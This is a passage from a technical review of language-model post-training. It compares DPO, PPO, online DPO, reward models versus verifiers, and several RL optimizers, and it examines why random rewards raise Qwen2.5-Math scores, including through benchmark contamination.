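| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| Mean difference | | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 |

PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, but only its advantage in coding is consistent across them. Its gain in safety over DPO comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO but only to 79.4 with PPO. Most of the gain in reasoning and loss in truthfulness comes from Nectar. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely to write out their working on mathematics problems, which may explain some of the reasoning gain.

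Better reward models improved PPO training less than expected. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the benefit of best-of-16 sampling from 5.8 points to 10.3. But the overall average after PPO training rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly because the GSM8K score rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on a wider mix of data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8 but slightly lowered the policy's average. The choice of prompts mattered for narrow goals. With the larger reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, the policy reached 62% on GSM8K, but a broader mix with extra mathematics and code prompts didn't improve the overall average.

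Ivison and colleagues rank preference data first in importance, then the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Scores varied by 9.5 points across datasets, much more than the 0.1 to 1.2 points between the algorithms. But the ranking depends on the options they tried, since 14 datasets of very uneven quality and size leave more room for variation than two well-tuned algorithms. Their results on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fit the same pattern. DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with the larger reward model, although one sentence of the paper mistakenly puts DPO ahead. With the mixed prompts, PPO fell to 58.9, below its starting score of 61.3.

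### Reward models and fresh samples

PPO uses a different loss from DPO, has a separate reward model, and trains on fresh samples from the current policy. A developer can have either of the last two without the other, though people often treat them as one difference.

| | Existing pairs | Fresh samples from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | DPO | Online DPO, labelled by the original judge |
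| Separate reward model | Reward distillation | PPO; online DPO, labelled by a reward model |

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes reward distillation, in which the developer trains a preference model on the pairs and then fits DPO's implicit rewards to that model's outputs. The policy generates nothing during training. Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but repeatedly samples new responses from the current policy and pairs them. If the people or program that labelled the original pairs also label the new ones, only the sampling changes. In practice, human labelling is too slow for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual recipe, in which a reward model scores several responses and the developer pairs the best with the worst. This changes both the sampling and the source of the labels.

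Swamy and colleagues used this version to investigate why PPO-style training does better. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and used the DPO loss throughout, so the optimizer couldn't explain any difference. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline policy's, and the gap was roughly the same at every dataset size they tried.

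This is puzzling, because all of the reward model's information about human preferences comes from the pairs, and sampling from the policy adds none. More data of the same kind doesn't explain the gap either, since nearly tripling the data for online DPO, with extra prompts labelled by the reward model, brought almost no improvement.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to learn what makes a finished summary good. DPO fits the same comparisons with a sum of token log-probabilities, so it has to learn how to write good summaries token by token. The simpler function is easier to learn from limited data. The reward model can then score summaries that no annotator has seen, and training only has to find a policy that scores well. Consistent with this explanation, reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's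 implicit rewards did, and a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as useful for best-of-N sampling as one the same size as the policy.

Swamy and colleagues also tried to eliminate online DPO's advantage over the offline policy. Online DPO improved on the offline policy by at most about one point for two-word summaries, where writing is hardly harder than judging, and not at all when the preferences came from ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. The second test is weaker evidence, since a reward model without access to the human summary would probably label new samples badly, which alone would remove the benefit. They claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

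One of their experiments nearly separates the effect of the reward model from that of fresh samples. They had GPT-4o label pairs sampled from the starting policy and trained on them with ordinary DPO. Using the reward model to label samples from the same policy gave roughly the same result, so the reward model did not help on its own. But when they drew new samples from the DPO-trained policy and labelled those with the reward model, the win rate rose again. The reward model seems useful mainly because it can score the policy's new responses after training has changed the policy. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, gives similar evidence. Policies trained offline became better at identifying the preferred response in a pair, but generated worse responses than policies trained online.

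Fresh samples don't always help. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF can remain strictly better than online DPO when the policy can't represent the optimum, even with accurate labels and a sampling scheme designed to align the two objectives. Online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO when the reward model and the policy have the same limitations, because it gathers comparisons where they help improve the current policy.

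Later experiments suggest that fresh samples matter more than the choice between DPO's loss and a policy-gradient one. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared the methods on tasks with and without checkable answers. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both did much better than offline DPO. A semi-online version, which only occasionally updates the model that generates the samples, performed nearly as well as the fully online methods. This is useful for training agents with long rollouts, because training can continue while the slow rollouts finish. *OffSeeker* avoids online sampling for such agents because of its cost.

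## Experiments that change one part at a time

The comparisons of DPO with PPO kept the starting model fixed and, in the best cases, the preference data too. But an RLHF model and an RLVR model usually differ in their prompts as well as their reward. The prompts are users' requests for RLHF and often mathematics problems for RLVR. In many cases the optimizer differs too. If the RLVR model solves more equations, we can't tell from the two models' benchmark scores whether the cause is the verifier, the practice on equations or the optimizer.

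### Crossing the prompts with the reward

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the effect of the prompts from that of the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same PPO recipe in every run: 5,000 prompts, 15 passes through them, one response per prompt and no KL penalty. A run processed 60 batches and took about three hours on eight GPUs. The prompts came from three pools:

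- Math: competition problems
- Web: questions from many subjects, mostly scientific and technical, with reference answers
- Chat: open-ended requests from UltraFeedback

A rule-based verifier checked the Math answers, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model compared the Web answers with reference answers. The other reward source was an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preferences, which did not use reference answers. The reward model could score responses from any pool, but neither verifier could score Chat responses, so the combination of Chat and a verifier is missing.

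The table gives scores in percent. MATH-500 and AIME test mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use open-ended requests. A language model compares each of the policy's responses with one from a version of GPT-4, and the score is the policy's win rate. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for response length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
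|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All five trained models scored within 2.2 points of each other on MATH-500. The model trained on Chat prompts almost matched the one trained on Math prompts with a verifier, although only about 4% of the Chat prompts were mathematical. The Math and Web pools contained almost no programming, yet training on them with a verifier improved HumanEval scores as much as training on Chat prompts did. The verifier had a small advantage on MBPP, a second programming test, where models trained with it on these two pools scored 61% to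 62% and those trained with the reward model scored 56% to 58%.

The conversation scores vary far more. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Math prompts and 12.7 with Web prompts. Yin and colleagues explain that a preference reward matters more when good responses can differ in more than the final answer, which is more often the case for the Web questions than for competition problems.

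The reward therefore doesn't account for a fixed share of the 31.3-point gap between the verifier on Math prompts and the reward model on Chat prompts. If we change the reward and then the prompts, the reward accounts for 4.4 points and the prompts for 26.9. If we go through the Web prompts instead, the reward accounts for 12.7 points and the two prompt changes for 5.2 and 13.4.

Conversation scores also rose with more prompts, but longer training may explain most of the increase. With 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 Chat prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 34.8, 46.4 and 61.2. The runs made the same number of passes over their prompts, so they trained for 15, 30 and 60 batches. The run with 5,000 prompts had scored 42.4 after 20 batches and 45.1 after 40, close to what the smaller pools reached with similar amounts of training.

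### Mixing the rewards and changing their order

Developers often want one model to be good at both mathematics and conversation. In the mixed runs below, half of the 5,000 prompts came from each pool. The sequential runs had two full stages, so they had twice as much training.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math and Chat mixed, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
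| Math with verifier and Chat with reward model, mixed | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Web with verifier and Chat with reward model, mixed | 77.6 | 11.4 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Math with verifier, then Chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web with verifier, then Chat with reward model | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat with reward model, then Math with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
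| Chat with reward model, then Web with verifier | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

The first two rows use the same prompts and differ in the reward for the Math half. Yin and colleagues conclude that the verifier slightly improves results on competition mathematics but makes conversation somewhat worse. The gain is doubtful, because when they repeated the first run with another random seed, it scored 80.6 on MATH-500 and 14.4 on AIME, about the same as the run with the verifier. The loss on AlpacaEval 2 is clearer, since the repeat scored 52.5, but it could also come from how they scaled the rewards. In the runs with two rewards, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale, and this factor affects how strongly the Chat half influences the shared weights.

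The order of the stages mattered too. Starting with the Math verifier gave the highest MATH-500 score, but adding that stage after the Chat run lowered AlpacaEval 2 from 61.2 to 52.2. Adding the Web verifier instead lowered it by less than a point. These models had twice the training, so the 83.2 on MATH-500 isn't evidence that training with two rewards improves mathematical performance more than training with one. A second stage with the same verifier would be the right comparison.

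### How far the result extends

Yin and colleagues repeated four of the runs on Qwen3-8B-Base. Training with the verifier on Math prompts and with the reward model on Chat prompts again produced similar scores on MATH-500 (82.4 and 81.0) but very different scores on AlpacaEval 2 (35.6 and 63.6). When the 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with either of two smaller reward models from the same family, it scored about 54 on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 61.2, still well above both verifier runs.

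The size of the difference depends on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the main judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval 2 scores fell from 29.9 to 8.9 for the verifier on Math prompts and from 61.2 to 21.9 for the reward model on Chat prompts. The Chat run scored more than twice as high as the Math run under both judges. It also still led on Arena-Hard, by 77.0 to 62.8, after an adjustment for length and formatting, so length doesn't fully explain the difference. But both judges are language models, and they may favor some of the same qualities as the reward model that human readers don't. Human ratings would settle whether the Chat run produced better conversation or a style that models favor.

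The claim that the type of reward hardly matters for mathematics needs more caution. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may itself encode correctness. This could explain the result on Math prompts because, as with a noisy verifier, the expected update favours correct responses over wrong ones if they score higher on average. In that case, both rewards carry information about correctness, so the experiment doesn't compare rewarding correctness with rewarding something else. The explanation is weaker for the Chat run, which included only about 220 mathematical prompts.

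Training may also have brought out mathematical ability that the base model already had. After a single pass, or four batches, MATH-500 scores had risen from 71.6 to between 75.6 and 77.2 in the four runs measured, about half to three quarters of the final gain. Training with the verifier on Math prompts also cut the share of Arena-Hard responses that hit the length limit from a quarter to 3%, and learning to finish an answer would help on almost any benchmark.

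Yin and colleagues argue against such an explanation because, in their analysis of MATH-500 errors, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of responses to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare throughout. However, they counted endless repetition and bare restatements of the problem as reasoning errors, so tidier output could account for part of the drop. On a similar budget, supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 conversations instead lowered the MATH-500 score to 46.2.

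Some Qwen models improve on mathematics benchmarks even with random rewards, so relying on one model family would be especially risky here. Yin and colleagues therefore also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model.

| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Math, verifier | 46.8 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Web, verifier | 42.6 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
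| Math, reward model | 47.8 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

The conversation results show the same pattern as before, but more clearly. The verifier barely changed the Llama model's conversation scores, whereas it had raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 4.3 to 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2. Much of that rise probably came from the base model learning to give orderly answers. The mathematics results are less informative because none of the rewards improved the Llama model much, which left little room for differences between them.

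A longer run might widen the gap between the rewards on hard problems. On average over AIME 2024 and 2025, the verifier run on Math prompts led the Chat run by 0.2 points after one pass, 1.3 after five, 1.6 after ten and 3.5 after fifteen. This is weak evidence, because the two exams have only 60 problems in total and the Chat run beat the verifier on AIME with the 8-billion-parameter model. The recipe also limited responses to 3,072 tokens, too few for the long chains of thought that developers often use correctness rewards to train. The experiment shows that a short run can improve a base model's mathematics without a verifier, but not that a preference reward could replace the verifier in a run like DeepSeek-R1's.

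### One reward, several optimizers

Other experiments keep the reward fixed and change the optimizer. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer requests by chaining calls to software tools. To find open French restaurants nearby, for example, the model must look up the time and the user's location, search for restaurants there, and filter the results twice. The reward gives partial credit for a well-formed response, valid tool names and arguments, and calls that run without errors, but the largest part of the reward depends on the final answer.

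Kulkarni and colleagues trained with this reward under three optimizers. Final accuracy was 97.2% with GRPO, 98.6% with a version of GRPO that normalizes advantages over the batch, and 93.2% with DAPO. Changing the reward while keeping batch-normalized GRPO made a much larger difference. Accuracy was 66.2% with credit for only the format and the final answer, and 67.5% with credit for matching a reference sequence of calls. They conclude that the reward is the main cause of the improvement.

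The simplest reward failed partly because the untrained model, without examples in its prompt, solved none of the test tasks that needed two or more calls. A reward for the final answer therefore had few successes to reinforce, and changing the advantage formula wouldn't have produced more.

The near-agreement between optimizers is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three are variants of GRPO. Kulkarni and colleagues also made only one update per batch. PPO-style clipping has no effect in that case, so DAPO's clipping range, which is wider than GRPO's, can't have mattered. The optimizers also differed more on some tasks than the overall average suggests. On tasks with three calls, DAPO solved 76% and batch-normalized GRPO solved all of them. On tasks with six calls, DAPO solved 70%, but the published percentages fit a test set with only ten such tasks, which would mean that DAPO solved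 seven and batch-normalized GRPO solved nine.

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared more distinct optimizers. They followed the set-up of Search-R1, an agent that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia, and trained Qwen2.5-7B to give answers that exactly match the reference.

| Optimizer | Accuracy, all questions | Searches per question | Accuracy, one-step questions | Searches per one-step question |
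|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 43.7% | 1.35 | 52.0% | 1.02 |
| GRPO | 43.3% | 1.44 | 51.2% | 1.03 |
| PPO | 42.2% | 1.97 | 52.0% | 1.96 |

 

Overall accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points across PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO. PPO had the lowest average but came first on three of the seven benchmarks (HotpotQA, Bamboogle and PopQA). The policies differed more clearly in how often they searched. On questions that need one search, the PPO policy searched about twice and the REINFORCE policy once, with the same accuracy. The reward doesn't depend on the number of searches, so both habits can earn the same score, and which one the policy learns depends on the training path. Xu and colleagues also report that GRPO was the least stable of the three.

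They also changed the reward while keeping PPO as the optimizer. Replacing exact match with F1, a measure of word overlap, lowered accuracy from 42.2% to 39.1%. Adding small penalties for failing to search or to answer raised it to 42.9%. Changing the reward therefore shifted accuracy by up to 3.8 points, compared with 1.5 for changing the optimizer. As in Ivison and colleagues' comparison of datasets and algorithms, these ranges depend on which rewards and optimizers were tried.

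Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, found a larger difference between optimizers. Their agent, which searches the live web for up to ten turns, learned from significantly fewer samples with RLOO than with GRPO. They report that removing GRPO's divisions by response length and by the standard deviation doesn't explain the advantage. They attribute it to RLOO being *on-policy*, which means each update uses rollouts from the current policy. Their GRPO runs were off-policy and learned partly from rollouts from an earlier version of the policy. This is a difference in how they ran the two algorithms, since a developer can also run GRPO on-policy with one update per batch, as Kulkarni and colleagues did.

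### The final plateau and the speed of reaching it

A single score at the end of training can't distinguish an optimizer that learns slowly from one that stops improving early. The S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fit to each run separates the two. It gives the pass rate $R$ after an amount of computation $C$:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the initial pass rate and $A$ is the plateau. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises.

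Two of the fits, for runs that allowed about 14,000 and 32,000 tokens per response, show that the better limit can depend on when training stops. The values below are calculated from the published parameters and an invented starting pass rate of 0.40 for both runs.

| GPU-hours | Shorter responses | Longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.565 | 0.443 |
| 16,000 | 0.604 | 0.562 |
| 50,000 | 0.609 | 0.631 |
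| Plateau | 0.610 | 0.645 |

The shorter limit would be the better choice for a run of 16,000 GPU-hours, but not for one of 50,000. Larger batches also slowed learning at first but raised the plateau, from 0.61 to 0.645. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter policy with Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model, raised the plateau to 0.71. Changing the number of rollouts per prompt while keeping the total batch size fixed made little difference.

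Khatri and colleagues found the large effects of the loss function and numerical precision on the plateau when they changed a basic GRPO-like recipe. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The plateaus of these runs all stayed within about 0.02 of each other, roughly the variation among three identical runs. Reversing a choice mostly slowed learning. For example, replacing the new loss with the old DAPO loss lowered the steepness $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77.

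The two sets of results are compatible if some of the choices fix the same problem. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling. Higher precision reduces this error, and the new loss, CISPO, is less sensitive to it. For example, if a token with a positive advantage has a ratio of 1.5, DAPO with an upper limit of 1.26 drops it from the gradient. CISPO keeps the token and only caps its weight, so with a cap of 5 the token has a weight of 1.5. A recipe with one of these fixes would gain less from the other. Higher precision still helped on Llama-4 Scout, however, so it isn't always redundant.

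Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about the effect of the method used to overlap sampling with training. In the abstract, they list it among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in an appendix they say it also affects the plateau. The reversal experiment supports the abstract, because going back to the older method changed the plateau by no more than the margin of error.

### Why the comparisons disagree

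Differences in when training stopped explain some of the conflicting results. In the experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues, DAPO reached a training reward of about 0.9 by step 100, while ordinary GRPO stayed between 0.72 and 0.75 until about step 350 and then rose to nearly 0.9. Someone who stopped at step 300 would have reported a large difference between the optimizers. The early gain from partial credit that Li and colleagues found also disappeared with further training.

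Tuning can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Khatri and colleagues found that raising DAPO's upper clipping limit first raised the plateau and then lowered it, while CISPO gave similar results with caps of 4, 5 and 8. The published clipping range for GSPO, another recent loss, didn't work well on their model, but a range more than ten times wider did. GSPO runs also sometimes collapsed, and they couldn't find out why. If researchers compare optimizers at default settings, the result may depend on which defaults happen to suit their model, so an optimizer could look bad in one study and competitive in another. Such comparisons also favour methods that tolerate a wide range of settings.

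Longer tasks probably make differences in stability more visible. The tool-calling policy writes its whole chain of calls in one response, whereas Wan and colleagues' agent takes up to ten turns and can fill a context of 32,000 tokens. Long rollouts are more likely to hit a length limit, and Khatri and colleagues found that training typically became unstable once 10% to 15% of responses were cut off. Developers also have more reason to reuse old rollouts when new ones are slow to generate, and Wan and colleagues attribute GRPO's disadvantage to this reuse. But these studies also differ in their models, rewards and software, so the effect of task length is still a guess. A direct test could use Kulkarni and colleagues' tasks, vary the length of the tool chains, tune each optimizer separately, and use fresh rollouts for every update.

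## Gains from random rewards

Comparing two rewards shows which one works better, but not whether the information in either reward caused the model's improvement. A developer can test this by replacing the reward with a coin flip and changing nothing else. If the model's scores still rise, that information can't be the reason.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, on competition problems. They used GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and varied only the reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

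| Reward | Which responses earn a 1 | MATH-500 after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | those that match the reference answer | 78.5% | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | those that match the starting model's most common answer | 76.5% | +27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | those that match a common wrong answer | 73.5% | +24.1 |
| Coin flip | a random half | 70.8% | +21.4 |
| Format | those with an answer in a box | 63.2% | +13.8 |

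Coin-flip rewards produced almost three quarters as much gain as correct rewards. The gains from rewarding format and incorrect labels are less puzzling because those rewards carry some information. A response must state a readable answer to earn either one, and many of the incorrect labels were close to the right answer.

Random rewards also raised accuracy when the chance of a reward wasn't 50%. Giving each response a 70%, 30% or even 0.1% chance eventually raised it by 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% of the groups of 16 responses contain a rewarded one, and the other groups contribute nothing to the update. But Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

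### Why the average update is zero

Under a coin flip, the advantage $A$ doesn't depend on the response and averages zero. The expected update is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

When coin flips set the rewards for the four answers to 17 × 24, the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 are as likely as 0, 0, 1, 1, and the two outcomes give opposite updates. This holds even if most of a model's responses are correct, because most of the rewarded responses and most of the penalized ones are then correct.

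This calculation applies to the average, and a single run can still change the policy substantially. Coin-flip rewards produce advantages as large as those from a verifier on a problem the policy solves half the time, so every update changes the weights, but in a random direction.

Average accuracy can also change even when the average change in the weights is zero. Suppose a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, and random training either raises or lowers the log-odds of success by 1, with equal probability. Its pass rate becomes either 23% or 4%, an average of about 14%. For a policy that starts at 90%, the same shifts lower the average to 86%, and at 50% they cancel out. An average gain across runs therefore doesn't prove that the optimizer favours good responses. But this effect alone probably can't explain a rise of 21 points from a starting accuracy near 50%.

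### How clipping can favour existing habits

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping in GRPO breaks the symmetry. Clipping drops a token from the gradient once its probability ratio $\rho_t$ has moved past $1+\epsilon$ or $1-\epsilon$ in the direction that its advantage pushes. Let $\mu$ be the average of the advantage with negative values counted as zero. Under a coin flip, the average weight on $\nabla_\theta\rho_t$ is

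$$\begin{cases}+\mu & \text{if }\rho_t<1-\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{if }1-\epsilon<\rho_t<1+\epsilon\\ -\mu & \text{if }\rho_t>1+\epsilon\end{cases}$$

Inside the clipping range, positive and negative advantages cancel. Outside it, only the advantages that push the token back towards the range remain.

Shao and colleagues argue that over many batches, clipping concentrates the policy on what it already tends to write, even though it pulls the policy back towards the old one. This happens because probabilities can't exceed 1. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before clipping pushed it down, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. A token with a probability of 0.02 gets pushed down as soon as it passes 0.024.

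One useful habit of this kind in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code in its responses, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses to MATH-500 contained code. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. This estimate is rough because the questions the model first answered without code may be harder or easier than the rest.

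Shao and colleagues also got the model to write code without any training, by making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but the same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. One OLMo2 model already wrote code in 98% of its responses but was more accurate when it didn't. An optimizer that amplifies existing habits would therefore help some models and not others, which matches the experimental results.

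### Whether clipping is responsible

To test their explanation, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways, and random rewards no longer gave reliable gains. Two of the methods worked by making one update per batch instead of eight, so those runs also had far fewer updates in which to improve. The third method deleted clipping from the loss. Its results varied greatly, and some runs reached high accuracy.

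In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared optimizers by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward by regression, but changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, which both use clipping. They also tested a choice between two equally good options, without a language model. GRPO drifted towards whichever option it was initially more likely to choose, while REINFORCE did not.

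Oertell and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to heuristics such as clipping and normalization. Normalization alone can't favor some responses over others on average, because an advantage computed from coin-flip rewards still averages zero and doesn't depend on the response after it is divided by the group's standard deviation. Clipping is a more likely cause, but GRPO raised the language model's accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another, which looks more like chance than a consistent bias towards useful behavior.

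In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation, concluding that clipping can't supply a meaningful signal. They trained the same model with nearly the same settings and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

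The calculation isn't decisive, because it compares sizes without considering direction. The large part has a random sign and mostly cancels over time, while a small bias in a constant direction accumulates. After $n$ updates, random steps add up to about $\sqrt n$ times the size of one step, and constant steps add up to $n$ times. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would overtake it after about $17^2$, or 290, updates. The bias may be much smaller, but the bound doesn't rule out an effect over a full run.

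Their training runs are better evidence. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues also measured the policy's *entropy*, which is higher when its responses are more varied. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in either case, so concentrating the policy on fewer responses doesn't reliably make it more accurate. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, it made little progress even with clipping.

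The two groups used different training software and prompts, and the prompt strongly affects this model's accuracy. Shao and colleagues tested several prompts on the model before training. A paragraph of "lorem ipsum", meaningless Latin placeholder text, raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8%. This 19.4-point gain, made without any training, is nearly as large as the 21.4-point gain from random rewards.

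Much of the apparent gain from random rewards may come from a starting score that is too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, substantially lowers the base model's accuracy. Reinforcement learning mostly restored the accuracy the model had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu report that scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues' paper, differ from official or standardized evaluations.

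### Memorized test problems

Another explanation for the gains on MATH-500, proposed by Wu and colleagues, is that Qwen's pretraining data contained the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

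The audit is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B memorized much of the test, but it doesn't show that random rewards work by helping the model recall it. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with nested fractions and powers. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

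However, this experiment changes the kind of mathematics as well as the contamination, and Wu and colleagues used these problems for both training and testing. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with long decimal calculations, so the result also fits the explanation based on habits.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As they trained it with incorrect labels, the correct answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to the model, while the full text of problem and answer became less predictable. They interpret this as a sign that the model goes directly from the prompt to a stored answer, bypassing reasoning. Llama and OLMo2 didn't show this pattern. Yan and colleagues could also raise or lower performance on the contaminated tests by scaling the activity of certain middle-layer neurons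 up or down.

Such control over performance is better evidence of a mechanism than a correlation would be, but parts of the analysis assume the conclusion. Yan and colleagues treat a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, but a question that the model learned to solve would also meet this definition. The test of predictability also used incorrect labels, which carry some information, instead of random rewards.

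Contamination less easily explains the results on Minerva, where Yan and colleagues report some of their largest changes from uninformative rewards. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each Minerva problem, it completed only one of the 272 problems (0.37%). The model could have memorized answers without memorizing the problems' exact wording, but the evidence for contamination is much weaker for Minerva than for MATH-500.

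### What the starting model can already reach

Chen and colleagues think the strength of the starting model matters more than contamination. They used random rewards to train a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and it improved, although ordinary Llama models usually got worse. In one run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model didn't gain as much.

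This shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. Chen and colleagues also take it as evidence against contamination, but they say that both the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

A more basic problem is that their theory can explain why training on random rewards disturbs a strong model less, but not why the model improves. For a group of $G$ responses with $n_c$ correct, they calculate how much less total advantage the correct responses get from a coin-flip reward than from a perfect verifier. The average loss is $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. In a group of 16, this is 4 when 8 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so stronger models lose less. But $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ is also exactly the total advantage a perfect verifier would have given the correct responses, so a coin flip removes the whole useful signal on average, for strong and weak models alike.

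Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the role of the starting model more directly, using two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published copies from throughout its training. The first checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, which used mostly web text. The second came from early in *mid-training*, the next stage, which used a smaller selection of high-quality data. Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on the same stored rollouts with the same coin flips, then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. Each row covers 16 runs.

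| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from the same data, so rollout quality can't fully explain the gains. Leaked test problems can't either, since the problems were new.

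The 80% run is unrepresentative. The 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, or 72 in total, and this run accounts for 66.5 of them. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average. The gains in the last row are spread more widely, averaging about 12 points even without the best run.

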